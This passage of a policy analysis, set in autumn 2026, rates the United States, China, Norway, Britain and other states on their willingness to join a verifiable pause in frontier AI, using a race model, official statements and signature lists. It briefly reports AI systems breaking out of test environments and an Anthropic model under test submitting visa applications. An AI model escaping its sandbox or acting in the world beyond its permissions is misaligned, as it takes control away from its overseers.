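| Capability position | Ahead by six or seven months | Close behind, with strong open models |
| National power | Has a secure nuclear deterrent and, with its allies, controls most of the chip supply chain | Has nuclear weapons but needs chip technology that the United States restricts |
| Domestic institutions | The president can cut off access to models quickly, but AI investment is huge and a treaty needs two-thirds of the Senate | Leaders can order a halt quickly, but outsiders would struggle to check it |
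| Historical experience | The end of the nuclear test moratorium taught officials to distrust uninspected promises | Schoolbooks teach that foreigners defeated China because it had fallen behind |
| Predicted position | Safety rules without limits on speed (step 1) | Safety rules and general support for the UN, but no halt while the chip controls last (step 1) |

An episode in May suggested that the United States would be hard to persuade, although its capability position alone should have made it easier to persuade than China. Trump was due to sign an order giving the government access to the most capable new models 90 days before their release. He postponed signing after objections from industry, including from his former AI adviser David Sacks, according to PPC Land's *trump signs ai order reviving the safety review he abolished*. Trump said he did not want to "get in the way of that lead"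 (binarybreakaway, 2026, *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*). The order he signed on 2 June set up a voluntary scheme with a 30-day period. Trump was unlikely to accept a year-long halt when he would not sign an order for a 90-day review.

The chip controls made China likely to refuse, and so did doubts about whether it could check what American companies were doing. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), a June analysis of an earlier Anthropic proposal, argued that a company could claim to have slowed down while continuing to develop models internally. It added that eight American technology firms had agreed in May to put advanced AI on the Pentagon's classified networks, where foreign inspectors would be least welcome. These doubts mirror American officials' usual worry about secret Chinese projects.

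### Washington's refusal

After Amodei's essay, Trump used Truth Social to dismiss the existential threat from AI as a "hoax". A president with a "high IQ", he wrote, was all the protection people needed. He also singled out Amodei and described his own criminal and regulatory powers over AI companies as "tremendous", as Roytburg (2026) reports in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*.

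He took the same position at the United Nations General Assembly on 22 September. According to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026), he said the United States totally rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, and that he was "not going to stifle growth". He added that the Department of Justice would watch AI closely. His rejection of a global scheme rules out step 2 of the scale, an international body that could act at capability thresholds, and his remark about growth comes close to ruling out any limit on speed. The next day, Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman were due to brief the UN Security Council on AI and international security at a session France had organised.

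Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, had already opposed a moratorium twice. On 13 September he said leaders should "resist Congress jumping in and imposing some sort of emergency moratorium", as Phifer (2026) reports in *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead*. Two days later he said a moratorium would make the country lose its edge to China. Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026) also quotes him telling AI companies that they could regulate themselves: "If they want to slow it down, they should."

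Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that laboratories should be held accountable for what they create but that staying ahead of China was important, according to *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

Johnson's argument is an objection to an American moratorium that China ignores. It has little bearing on one that China also observes, and Bessent's remark doesn't address that case either. Although Johnson rejected a transnational agency, he said that Trump and Xi Jinping needed to "keep tabs and make commitments to one another". He may only have meant that the two leaders should talk. But a conditional pause would require roughly what he described, with both governments making commitments and monitoring each other. Of the American officials' remarks that month, his was the most compatible with such a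 pause.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September, a week after the UN speech, Trump signed an AI safety agreement with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Its official name refers to "Super Intelligence", which is what the administration now calls all AI. The companies promised internal controls, audits and oversight by their boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The promises are voluntary and were described as "morally binding", and the agreement leaves room for federal legislation later (Free Press Journal, 2026, *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*).

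The September text had no dates. The administration's AI task force, which the director of national intelligence chairs, agreed on dates with the companies at a meeting in early December. Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

| What each company has said it will do | Due by the end of |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | December 2026 |
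| Appoint an outside auditor | December 2026 |
| Publish a plan and timetable for technical safety controls | December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls | January 2027 |
| Try to have an independent committee of its board meet to check compliance | January 2027 |

The first three are due after 8 December, the last date this comparison covers, so nobody can yet say whether the companies did what they promised. The deadlines also require less than they seem to. A company can meet the second by hiring an auditor, and Stan points out that there is no deadline for the auditor to finish. To meet the fifth deadline, a company only has to aim for a meeting.

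None of the commitments limits how fast a company may develop AI. Basu (2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. The commitments resemble the first step of Amodei's plan, which places outside evaluators in each company, but they leave out the second, which sets common limits on speed.

The Accord could still make a later pause easier. Inspectors would need people inside each company who know what it is training, and a company that already has a monitoring team and an auditor could provide them sooner. A rival government would probably give little weight to findings from auditors the companies had hired, but it might give them more if the same firm audited several companies and published the results.

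### Why the government refuses what company heads want

In the race model, a frontrunner 0.2 ahead joins a mutual pause no matter how little it fears catastrophe, but the model assumes racing carries a 15% risk. A president who calls the danger a hoax presumably thinks the risk is far lower.

If the perceived risk is 1% and nothing else changes, the frontrunner joins only when C, the cost of losing control, exceeds 0.31. More importantly, the choice then makes little difference, since with C at 0 racing is better than pausing by only about 0.002, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1. Losses that the race model leaves out will easily outweigh a difference that small, and Trump pointed to the main one, lost growth. Suppose C is 5 and a pause would cut the risk by one percentage point, a benefit of 0.05. If pausing also meant forgoing benefits from better AI worth 0.10, the government would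 have enough reason to refuse, even before considering the danger of Chinese cheating or the reaction of investors.

The government also has reason to doubt that a pause would preserve the lead. Days before Amodei's essay, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. China's commerce ministry called the accusation groundless and said that many AI companies use the technique, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). If the American agencies are right, Chinese companies could keep copying existing American models during a pause. But they could also copy American models without a pause, and those models would be better, so distillation is a stronger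 argument for guarding models closely than for refusing to pause.

The heads of the companies compete most closely with each other, so a slowdown that covered all of them would leave each in about the same place. The government, however, compares the whole country with China, so it sees a slowdown among American companies as a loss. None of the company heads is willing to slow down alone, and *Is it possible to slow down the development of AI?* (Geo News, 2026) reports that Amodei, Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis think rules set by the industry itself would be insufficient. Johnson's advice that companies should slow down if they want to doesn't solve the problem they had brought to the government.

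Companies also see the danger earlier, because the systems that broke out of their test environments in 2026 were theirs. Critics suspect other motives for the companies' warnings. Sacks told the companies that they faced "massive product-liability exposure" if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack, and several investors accused Anthropic of wanting regulation that would protect its lead. These motives may well be real, but the warnings could still be right, and the motives don't explain everything the companies have done. Altman says OpenAI has slowed its internal development even though this puts it at a real competitive disadvantage (Kanchwala, 2026, *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*), although outsiders can't easily check that.

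Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the fears overblown. His company sells chips to the developers, so it would lose sales in a slowdown even if the laboratories kept their rankings. A president who consults the whole industry will hear from people like Huang as well as from Amodei.

If low perceived risk is the main reason for the American refusal, an accident could change the government's position faster than any argument. In one small precedent, the task force took its first "action" after an Anthropic model under test submitted visa applications, according to *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). The incident was minor compared with the attack on Hugging Face, but it led to a government directive within weeks of the president's "hoax" post.

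### Beijing's replies to Amodei

In his essay, Amodei asked China to cooperate, but he also warned that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger to the world and urged the United States to hold China back by not selling it powerful chips or the equipment to make them. On 14 September, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun responded that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance of AI.

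Other Chinese institutions were harsher. The commerce ministry took the essay as more evidence that Washington wanted "technological hegemony" in AI. Stan (2026) observes in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that the ministry treated one executive's blog post as if it were White House policy. An earlier Global Times editorial called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI, "packed with containment provisions targeting China".

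The newspaper then quoted researchers who developed the argument. Xiang Ligang, who comments on telecoms and technology policy, said Amodei openly sought to widen the American lead while accepting that slowing AI would eventually need China's cooperation. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University noted that Anthropic competes with Chinese open models. Two days later, Qi quoted experts who saw no real conflict between American calls to slow down and American promises not to, since both served to contain China. One of them, the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua, predicted that "no company will actually slow down."

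These articles are good evidence of the position that the Chinese state wants its public and foreign readers to hear, but not of what Chinese experts think in general, because a state newspaper chooses whom to quote. They also contain an argument that would hold no matter who made it. Amodei wrote that he wanted to keep "democracies' AI lead over autocracies as large as possible", and any Chinese official who read this would expect the slowdown to leave China further behind.

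Guo's tone was different on 15 September, when a reporter asked about the American calls for a slowdown and how China assessed the risks. He said that the speed of AI's development made it more important to "promptly strengthen safeguards to prevent it from getting out of control", and that China supported the United Nations as the main channel for governing AI. He neither accepted nor rejected a slowdown in his full reply, which is in Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026).

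Two senior Chinese researchers, neither of whom speaks for the government, were blunter at a forum in Hong Kong around the start of December. Gao Wen directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and advises the government through China's national strategic advisory committee on AI. He said that "development is paramount" and that regulators should not curb progress over any single worry. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, said that evidence and market forces, not powerful figures with vested interests, should set the pace of AI.

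### Chinese concern about losing control

The Chinese government rejected Amodei's proposal but did not dismiss his worry. On 14 September, the day of Guo's first reply, Chinese authorities published the third edition of their AI Safety Governance Framework, which classifies risks and recommends countermeasures. It covers autonomous agents, cyberattacks by frontier models and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia University, sees "more common ground than people might assume" between Amodei and the Chinese government, according to The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026). The head of China's Ministry of State Security has also called for faster work on a system to manage AI's security risks.

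The researchers in Hong Kong were also seriously worried, and reportedly agreed that the industry was already dealing with recursive self-improvement. Xue Lan, who heads Tsinghua's institute for the international governance of AI, warned that companies may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits set for it. This is an important objection to any pause that begins only when a company reports reaching a threshold. Gong called for mandatory incident reporting and compared AI to civil aviation, where strict safety rules coexist with innovation.

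Even Gao accepted some limits, saying that restrictions should target systems that could go beyond their original design or rewrite their own goals. In his second essay, Amodei asks for a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. The two ideas overlap because a system that builds its successor could change that successor's goals. Negotiators seeking a first agreement that both countries might sign could start with a rule on self-improvement research instead of a cap on all large training runs. Such a rule would be harder to verify than a cap, because outsiders can see a data centre but not what research its software is doing.

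China's actions are less cautious than the framework. Its latest Five-Year Plan makes AI use one of its main development strategies, and local governments offer AI businesses funding and cheaper rent. The framework recommends measures but does not forbid any training. China has no comprehensive AI law, although the government confirmed in May that it was speeding up work on one. Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace warned that neither the US nor the Chinese government appears ready for a real loss of control.

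If official language is a fair guide, China is more worried than the United States, which it trails. In the race model, it is favourable for the trailing country to be the more worried one. But China's statements could be partly meant to make it look responsible while the American president talks of hoaxes.

### Is the objection to a pause or to the chip controls?

A test of sorts came on 8 December, just after Amodei said that he opposed a pause by the American industry alone but would support a "truly global, verifiable pause that included China". He thought such a pause was very unlikely, especially one that lasted, but wanted to try. His November essay had called pausing undesirable. The News International's *Anthropic CEO's global AI pause proposal draws response from China* (2026) quotes both his statement and the reply from China.

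A Bloomberg reporter asked the foreign ministry whether China would agree to such a measure. The question, as reported by the Chinese business news outlet 第一财经 in *中方是否支持各国协作讨论暂停AI开发的有关机制？* (2026), did not mention chips. The spokesperson, Mao Ning, said China had noted the remarks. She then repeated Guo's September wording on calibrating regulation and preventing loss of control, and said China supported in-depth exchanges on AI safety at the United Nations and other multilateral forums.

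The ministry accused the proposal's author of fearmongering when the proposal included chip controls, but was polite and noncommittal when it did not. The controls therefore seem to explain much of the hostility, though the ministry did not endorse the proposal even without them. One exchange can't settle the matter, since spokespeople rarely announce new policies in answer to a reporter, and relations between the two countries may have been warmer at the time. At the same briefing, spokesperson Mao Ning recalled that China and the United States had been allies in the Second World War (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on December 8, 2026*, 2026).

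Outside analysts read the Chinese position both ways. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute thinks the obvious question for Beijing is what cooperation on safety would look like if Washington also restricted China's access to computing power. On that view, China might respond differently to a different offer. Lian Jye Su of the research group Omdia says China is "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies, because it regards AI as a "core sovereignty capability" and has spent years narrowing the gap. That leaves open how China would respond to a pause it had helped to shape. Fudan's analysis raises two objections unrelated to chips: thousands of start-ups, universities and open-source communities also develop AI, and the technology could go through several generations while governments negotiated.

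The race model shows why the controls matter so much. The table below gives the value that C must exceed for each country to join a mutual pause, depending on how the pause affects the lead. It assumes an American lead of 0.2, a winner who takes everything and a 15% risk from racing.

| American lead by the end of the pause | United States joins if C exceeds | China joins if C exceeds |
|---|---|---|
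| Grows to 0.4 | any C | 3.85 |
| Stays at 0.2 | any C | 1.57 |
| Shrinks to 0.1 | 0.80 | any C |
| Disappears | 1.75 | any C |

If the controls stay, American companies will keep buying better chips during the pause, and the first row is the most likely case. To join, China would then have to fear catastrophe more than twice as much as it would if the pause froze the lead. If Washington relaxed the controls enough to halve the lead, China would join at any C, but the United States would join only if its own C exceeded 0.80. The exact figures depend on the model's assumptions, but under a wider range of assumptions, each concession on chips should still make China easier to persuade and the United States harder to persuade.

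If the United States offered to relax its chip controls in return for verified limits on frontier AI, China's response would show whether it objects to every pause. But only an American government that took the danger seriously would make that offer. As long as Washington dismisses the risk, China can blame the chip controls without saying what it would do if they were lifted.

### What the Trump–Xi meetings produced

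Trump and Xi met twice in the autumn, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. The first meeting led to a new dialogue on AI risks and a new channel for notifying each other about AI incidents, which the American government announced afterwards, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). By early December the status of both arrangements was unclear. Kanchwala notes that Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting on the subject in Shenzhen.

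The evidence for what the November meeting achieved comes from each side's statements. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said the leaders had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, while the Chinese account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Bessent went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks.

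| Meeting | Reported result | Basis | Would it limit development? |
|---|---|---|---|
| September, Washington | Dialogue on AI risks | American announcement | No |
| September, Washington | Channel for notifying incidents | American announcement | No |
| November, Shenzhen | Need for "joint guardrails" | Trump's remarks | Unknown, as he gave no details |
| November, Shenzhen | AI "always under human control" | Chinese account | Not without a definition of control |
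| November, Shenzhen | Humans involved in military decisions | Bessent's remarks | No |

The phrase about human control could support a strict policy or none. Read strictly, it would bar a government from letting anyone build a system its makers could not be sure of controlling, which is close to what supporters of a pause want. But a government could also satisfy it by requiring an off switch. Bessent's version is narrower because it covers only how armies use AI, not how companies train it.

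The incident channel is the most useful of the five for a future pause. If it works, each government will learn about accidents that the other would otherwise hide, and news of a serious accident could make both governments see more danger at the same time. The channel would also be an easy test of honesty, since a state that fails to report a known incident can hardly expect its rival to believe its denials of secret training runs. But none of this can happen until the two sides agree on what counts as an incident. In Hong Kong, Gong recommended that they start by aligning their definitions of AI accidents and deciding which ones each must report.

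### Placing the two states on the scale

As of 8 December 2026, the United States and China are both at step 1, and both have frontier development to stop. This matches the predictions, though guessing step 1 for every country would also have been right for these two. Profiles based on capability position alone would have failed, because they would have predicted that the United States, as the leader, would be more open to a pause. Its government refused more plainly than China's did.

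**The United States** barely reaches step 1, which requires a rule that makes developers test, report or undergo audits. The Accord includes such measures but isn't binding, so the rating depends on the laws of California, New York and Illinois, which are. A foreign negotiator would have good reason to prefer a rating of 0, since treaty partners don't negotiate with individual US states, and both the president and the Speaker have publicly rejected limits on the pace of development.

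The best argument for a higher rating is that the administration has done more than it says. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that by May it was preparing to act as a gatekeeper for the most powerful new models. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees a "more cautious, custodial stance" in the June order and a national security memorandum that followed four days later. The government also used export controls in June to force two Anthropic models out of public use. The Center for American Progress notes that the government reportedly finished a voluntary framework for frontier developers in August but did not publish it. A government that can remove a model from the market within days might also be capable of a sudden deal with Xi. But these measures all concern who may use a model or see it first, and none slowed the training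 of new models.

**China** meets step 1 more clearly than the United States, because its national rules already require security assessments and the registration of algorithms. The case for a higher rating is its repeated support for a global framework under the United Nations and its warnings about loss of control. But China has not signed any text that would qualify for step 2. Like the United States, it did not join the September call by more than 20 countries for binding safety measures.

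China could be rated 0 on the grounds that Gao's remark describes the real policy and the official language is for show. The subsidies and the Five-Year Plan support that view. But no Chinese official has rejected all limits on the pace of AI, as Trump nearly did at the United Nations, and Mao passed up an easy opportunity to do so on 8 December.

| State | Evidence for a higher step | Evidence for a lower step |
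|---|---|---|
| United States | A federal law that makes audits compulsory would secure step 1. A written offer to halt if China does, with inspectors admitted at home, would mean step 3 | Congress overrides the state laws without replacing them |
| China | A signed text that lets a UN body act at capability thresholds would mean step 2. An offer to open its data centres to American inspectors as part of a mutual halt would mean step 3 | An official statement against any limit on pace, or a new AI law that drops the security assessments |

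Two of these could come fairly soon. China is preparing an AI law, and a clause allowing the government to stop a training run that crossed a danger threshold would be much better evidence than another statement from a spokesperson. In the United States, the Accord's January deadline will show whether six companies can agree on minimum standards without a law. If they miss it and the administration does nothing, it will be hard to argue against rating the federal government at 0.

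## States outside the top two: who signed what in autumn 2026

Governments without a frontier laboratory led two declarations on AI in autumn 2026, the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models in September and the Paris Call in November. Neither includes a request for states to pause. Both are still useful evidence of what countries other than the United States and China want, if one reads the lists of signatures carefully.

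### The September Call

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, published the Call on 21 September, nine days after Amodei's essay. Støre recruited at least some of the other leaders by text message. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, answered within ten minutes: "Of course. We're in" (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026, *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls*).

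*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) asks companies to adopt safety protocols that include mandatory testing before release, and to give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. It asks governments and regional organisations to coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents. It also asks UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses capability thresholds.

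The third request matters most for a pause, but it is modest. A body that convenes states could bring the United States and China to a meeting after a model had crossed a threshold. It could not order anyone to stop, and the Call names no thresholds. Norway's public broadcaster printed a stronger summary in *Støre med internasjonalt KI-initiativ* (Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen, 2026). It describes an institution that could summon states that cross the limits, which sounds much more like enforcement.

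A signature is weak evidence that a state has reached step 2 of the six-step scale, which is support for an international body that could act at capability thresholds. Convening is a kind of action, but exploring an institution is a weaker commitment than endorsing one.

The Call warns that AI development could outpace people's ability to manage the risks, but none of its requests is about speed. The next day, UN Secretary-General António Guterres went further and asked for "responsible pacing" in his farewell address to world leaders, according to *Statement*, a response from the Future of Life Institute (Aguirre, 2026).

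The first list had 20 countries: Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Ursula von der Leyen signed for the European Commission. Her signature doesn't commit the European Union's members, only eight of which were on the list.

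Published counts of signatories differ. *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), a press release, counts 22 leaders, including von der Leyen and both Finland's president and its prime minister. Aguirre's statement gives 22 countries, probably a confusion of leaders with countries. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Dutch government's version had 21 countries by 22 September. The Call remains open to new signatures, so any count should be dated. The calculations below use the first list.

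### The Paris Call

About 50 people joined the talks that President Macron hosted on 9 November, some of them online. They included heads of government, researchers and the leaders of major laboratories, according to Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities*. The fullest list of signatures, in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), has nine states: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. It also has nine companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. Google, Meta and xAI are not on the list.

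According to the Dutch list, all of them signed on 9 November. Canada posted its copy, Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), early that afternoon and edited it about six hours later, so details may still have been changing that evening.

Only Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway signed both texts. Germany, Spain and 13 others from the first September list are not on the November one. The September text was open to everybody, while the Paris text came out of a single meeting, so these absences don't show that 15 governments lost interest in seven weeks.

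| Subject | September Call | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Mandatory before release, with independent evaluation | A common framework for evaluation, with outside evaluators "where appropriate" |
| Incidents | Shared reports of serious incidents | Work towards common definitions and early warnings |
| Stopping a model | Nothing | Developers promise to be able to shut down models they control |
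| International body | Explore an institution that could convene states at capability thresholds | Explore whether a "cooperation mechanism" would help |
| Whistleblowers | Nothing | Governments promise secure channels and protection from retaliation |
| A pause in development | Nothing | Nothing |

The shutdown promise is the part of the Paris Call closest to a pause. It covers models in training and those a company uses only internally, and it gives "restrictions, pauses or shutdowns" as examples. A company that keeps the promise will have a working way to halt these models, but the text doesn't specify what would oblige the company to use it or who could order it to.

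The Frontier Safety Commitments, made at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, went further than the Paris Call on this point. In them, 16 companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they had set themselves. The Paris Call lists those commitments among its foundations but does not repeat the promise.

For governments, the Paris Call is evidence for step 1. They agree to safety standards overseen by national authorities, to publishing the non-sensitive findings of evaluations in a standard format, and to clarifying who is liable for large-scale damage. None of these commitments limits the speed of development.

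### What the missing signatures prove

None of the Security Council's five permanent members (the United States, China, Russia, France and the United Kingdom) was on the September list. It is tempting to conclude that the great powers rejected the Call together. But the list was short. If 20 of the 193 UN members had signed at random, the chance that all five would be missing is

(173/193) × (172/192) × (171/191) × (170/190) × (169/189) ≈ 0.58.

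A random list of this length would therefore omit all five more often than not. The chance of omitting all five would fall below 5% only if the list had at least 87 signatures.

Comparing large countries with each other is fairer, because states as different as Tuvalu and the United States are unlikely to behave alike. The G20 has 19 member countries, including all five permanent members of the UN Security Council. Five of the 19 signed: Australia, Canada, Germany, South Africa and Türkiye. None of these is a permanent member, but five names drawn at random from the 19 would also include no permanent member about one time in six (probability 0.17). That is more suggestive than 0.58, but it could still be chance.

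The framework mostly concerns the two states that have a frontier AI industry, the United States and China, and the test is even weaker for them. Twenty UN members chosen at random would include neither country 80% of the time, and five G20 countries chosen at random would include neither 53% of the time.

So the signatures can't show that having frontier AI makes a state refuse to sign. Officials' statements are better evidence because they reveal differences between non-signatories that a count of signatures misses. Trump attacked the whole idea of a global scheme, while The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) reports that China is not opposed to international oversight within the UN.

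The nine signatories on the November list include two permanent members of the UN Security Council, France and the United Kingdom. Nine states chosen at random would include two or more permanent members about 2% of the time. France was the host, however, and if its signature is taken as given, the chance that eight other states chosen at random would include at least one more permanent member rises to 16%.

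Nordic and Baltic countries stand out among the September signatories. Six of the eight signed, including Norway and Finland, which started the Call. If the other 18 signatories had been drawn at random from the remaining 191 UN members, the chance of four or more being Nordic or Baltic would have been about 1 in 1,300. That figure overstates the surprise, because anyone who searches a list for patterns will find some. Still, the pattern fits the way Støre recruited. Regular contact between a country's leader and Oslo or Helsinki seems to have mattered a good deal, and none of the four factors measures it. Timing could matter even within the region. Sweden, which did not sign, had held a general election eight days earlier.

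Governments that stayed away in September have signed other declarations on AI. China, India, Japan and France all signed the February 2025 Paris summit statement on inclusive and sustainable AI (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025). That statement was much milder, but the United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign it.

### Norway and Finland

Støre's position is stronger than the Call. According to Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026), he said on 16 September that the government would have stepped in if three heads of arms companies had announced that they were losing control of what they made. When he launched the Call, he said companies must develop the most advanced models at a pace that keeps people in control. Stubb, who started the Call with Støre, may want something different. He said that people could compete, cooperate or slow development down,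 and that he preferred cooperation.

Capability position seems to matter most for both countries, since neither has a frontier laboratory to lose. Norway's digitalisation minister, Torgeir Micaelsen, came close to saying so. When a radio interviewer questioned what an appeal would change, he conceded the point but said there was no other solution while a few companies in a few countries led frontier research.

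However, more than 160 other UN members also have no frontier laboratory and were not on the first list, so the lack of one can't explain why Norway and Finland led. Norway wants more AI as well as safer AI. In October, Urke (2026) reported in *Norge vil bidra til KI-kontroll* that the government was working on a new AI safety strategy, under a headline about the risk of falling even further behind. Three days after the Paris Call, Norway and Britain agreed to explore joint work on computing infrastructure, new AI hardware and military AI, as well as sharing test methods. Their agreement, the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), is not legally binding.

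### The United Arab Emirates

The Emirati foreign minister signed the September Call. The UAE isn't on the Dutch list for the Paris Call, but it joined a separate declaration on protecting children from AI, which dozens of countries signed in Paris (The National, *UAE joins French AI safety declaration to protect children*, 10 November 2026).

The obvious factor is the UAE's dependence on the United States. In May 2025 the two governments announced a planned five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, which needs American chips and therefore American export licences. The UAE therefore has reason to avoid texts that Washington dislikes, while a declaration about children is safe to sign.

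The September signature counts against this reading. Trump had already dismissed concerns about AI as exaggerated by then, though he did not attack a "globalist scheme" until the day after the Call appeared. Bahrain is an even better counterexample, because it signed both texts even though it hosts the US Navy's Fifth Fleet and depends on American protection at least as heavily.

Ambition could matter more than dependence. A rich state that hopes to build powerful AI would object to a low limit on training, but the Call sets none. The signature therefore doesn't show whether the Emirati government would accept a pause or fight it. The government's reaction to a draft with a specific limit, such as 10²⁴ operations, would be far more informative.

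### The United Kingdom

Britain did not join the September Call, although its prime minister, Andy Burnham, said the same week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's coming G20 presidency. Britain signed the Paris Call and then said it wanted to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026).

National power, particularly Britain's relationship with Washington, probably explains this best. A broker has to be acceptable to both sides, and signing a text that the American president was about to denounce would have made it harder for Britain to act as one. Britain had also joined the United States in refusing to sign the February 2025 statement.

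But Britain signed in November without the United States. Carney, who has his own plan for an international body, evidently didn't think signing the September Call would spoil it. Britain may also simply have preferred to lead its own initiative, as France may have.

Unlike Norway, Britain has frontier AI work to stop, because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. A British law against training or designing models beyond a certain limit would interrupt that work, even if Google could move much of it abroad. A British promise to limit its own AI development would therefore be more informative than a Norwegian one, but Britain has made none so far.

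### Japan

Japan did not sign the September text but signed the Paris Call in November. Unlike the September text, the Paris Call does not propose a new institution. The first foundation it mentions is the Hiroshima process, a set of principles and a code of conduct for AI developers that Japan launched as G7 chair in 2023. Japan may be comfortable with common standards for companies but wary of a body that could verify what states do.

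National power would be the factor behind any Japanese reluctance to pause frontier AI. Japan relies on American troops for its defence and has China as a neighbour, so it has more reason than most states to worry about how a pause would affect the balance of power. Its domestic policy also favours AI development, since its 2025 AI law promotes the technology and has no penalties for developers.

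Japan's alliance with the United States does not easily explain why it did not sign. Australia is also an American ally in the Pacific that worries about China, and its prime minister signed in September. Germany and Canada also depend on American protection, and both signed. The Japanese government may have objected to the text, or it may have been slow to reply to an invitation put together within days.

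### India

India signed neither text. In a September article, Stanciuc listed it among the biggest AI powers that were missing, along with the United States, China, Britain, France and Japan. Britain, France and Japan did sign in Paris, but India, like the two frontier states, did not.

An analyst could easily explain this by India's long exclusion from nuclear trade, which might make it distrust a call from mostly rich countries for an institution with verification powers. India co-chaired the February 2025 summit and then signed its statement, which was about wider access to AI and included no such institution.

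The evidence for that historical explanation is thin. The September Call also includes a promise not to widen the gap between countries in access to AI, and Kenya and South Africa both signed it, though they have their own reasons to distrust clubs of rich countries. India may not have refused to sign; it might not have been invited or had time. If the Indian government publicly objected to the proposed institution, that would support the historical explanation. If it signed a similar text from the UN, that would suggest that its objection was to the sponsors.

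| State | Rating, early December 2026 | Frontier development to stop? | Evidence that would raise the rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway, Finland | 2, weakly | No | Support for a draft treaty with named thresholds and inspections |
| United Arab Emirates | 2, weakly | Large data centres, but no model at the frontier | Agreement to let inspectors check what the Abu Dhabi campus trains |
| United Kingdom | 1, weakly | Yes, at a foreign-owned company | A G20 proposal that would also bind laboratories in London |
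| Japan | 1, weakly | No | A signature on a text with an international body |
| India | Too little evidence | No | Any text that commits it to rules for developers |

The British and Japanese ratings are weak because step 1 calls for a rule, and a declaration is only a promise to have one.

### Countries that gave up nuclear weapons

South Africa gave up its own nuclear weapons, and Kazakhstan, Ukraine and Belarus gave up the Soviet weapons on their territory. Of these four states, only South Africa and Kazakhstan were on the first September list. Two out of four is well above the overall rate of 20 in 193, and a list of 20 states chosen at random would include at least two of the four about 5% of the time.

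That result depends on which countries are in the group. Argentina, Brazil, South Korea, Sweden and Switzerland all abandoned nuclear weapons research or plans before they had a bomb, and none of them signed. If they are included, two of the nine countries signed, and at least that many would sign by chance about 24% of the time. Nobody had settled which countries belonged in the group before the list appeared, so an analyst could report either figure.

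The absences also have simpler explanations than nuclear history. Ukraine is at war and has urgent military uses for AI. Belarus is Russia's closest ally, and Norway and Finland are unlikely to have sought its president's support. South Africa, for its part, had held the G20 presidency the year before and is active in most UN debates. The September signatures fit the idea that disarmament makes a country more open to international control of AI, but barely support it.

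### Market access

States without a frontier laboratory can't carry out a pause, but they could change how much the states with one would lose by pausing. Aguirre wants every country to close its market to companies that fail basic safety requirements. He also wants licensing before development, criminal liability for executives and a halt to recursive self-improvement. The European Commission already has the power to withdraw a general-purpose model from the EU market.

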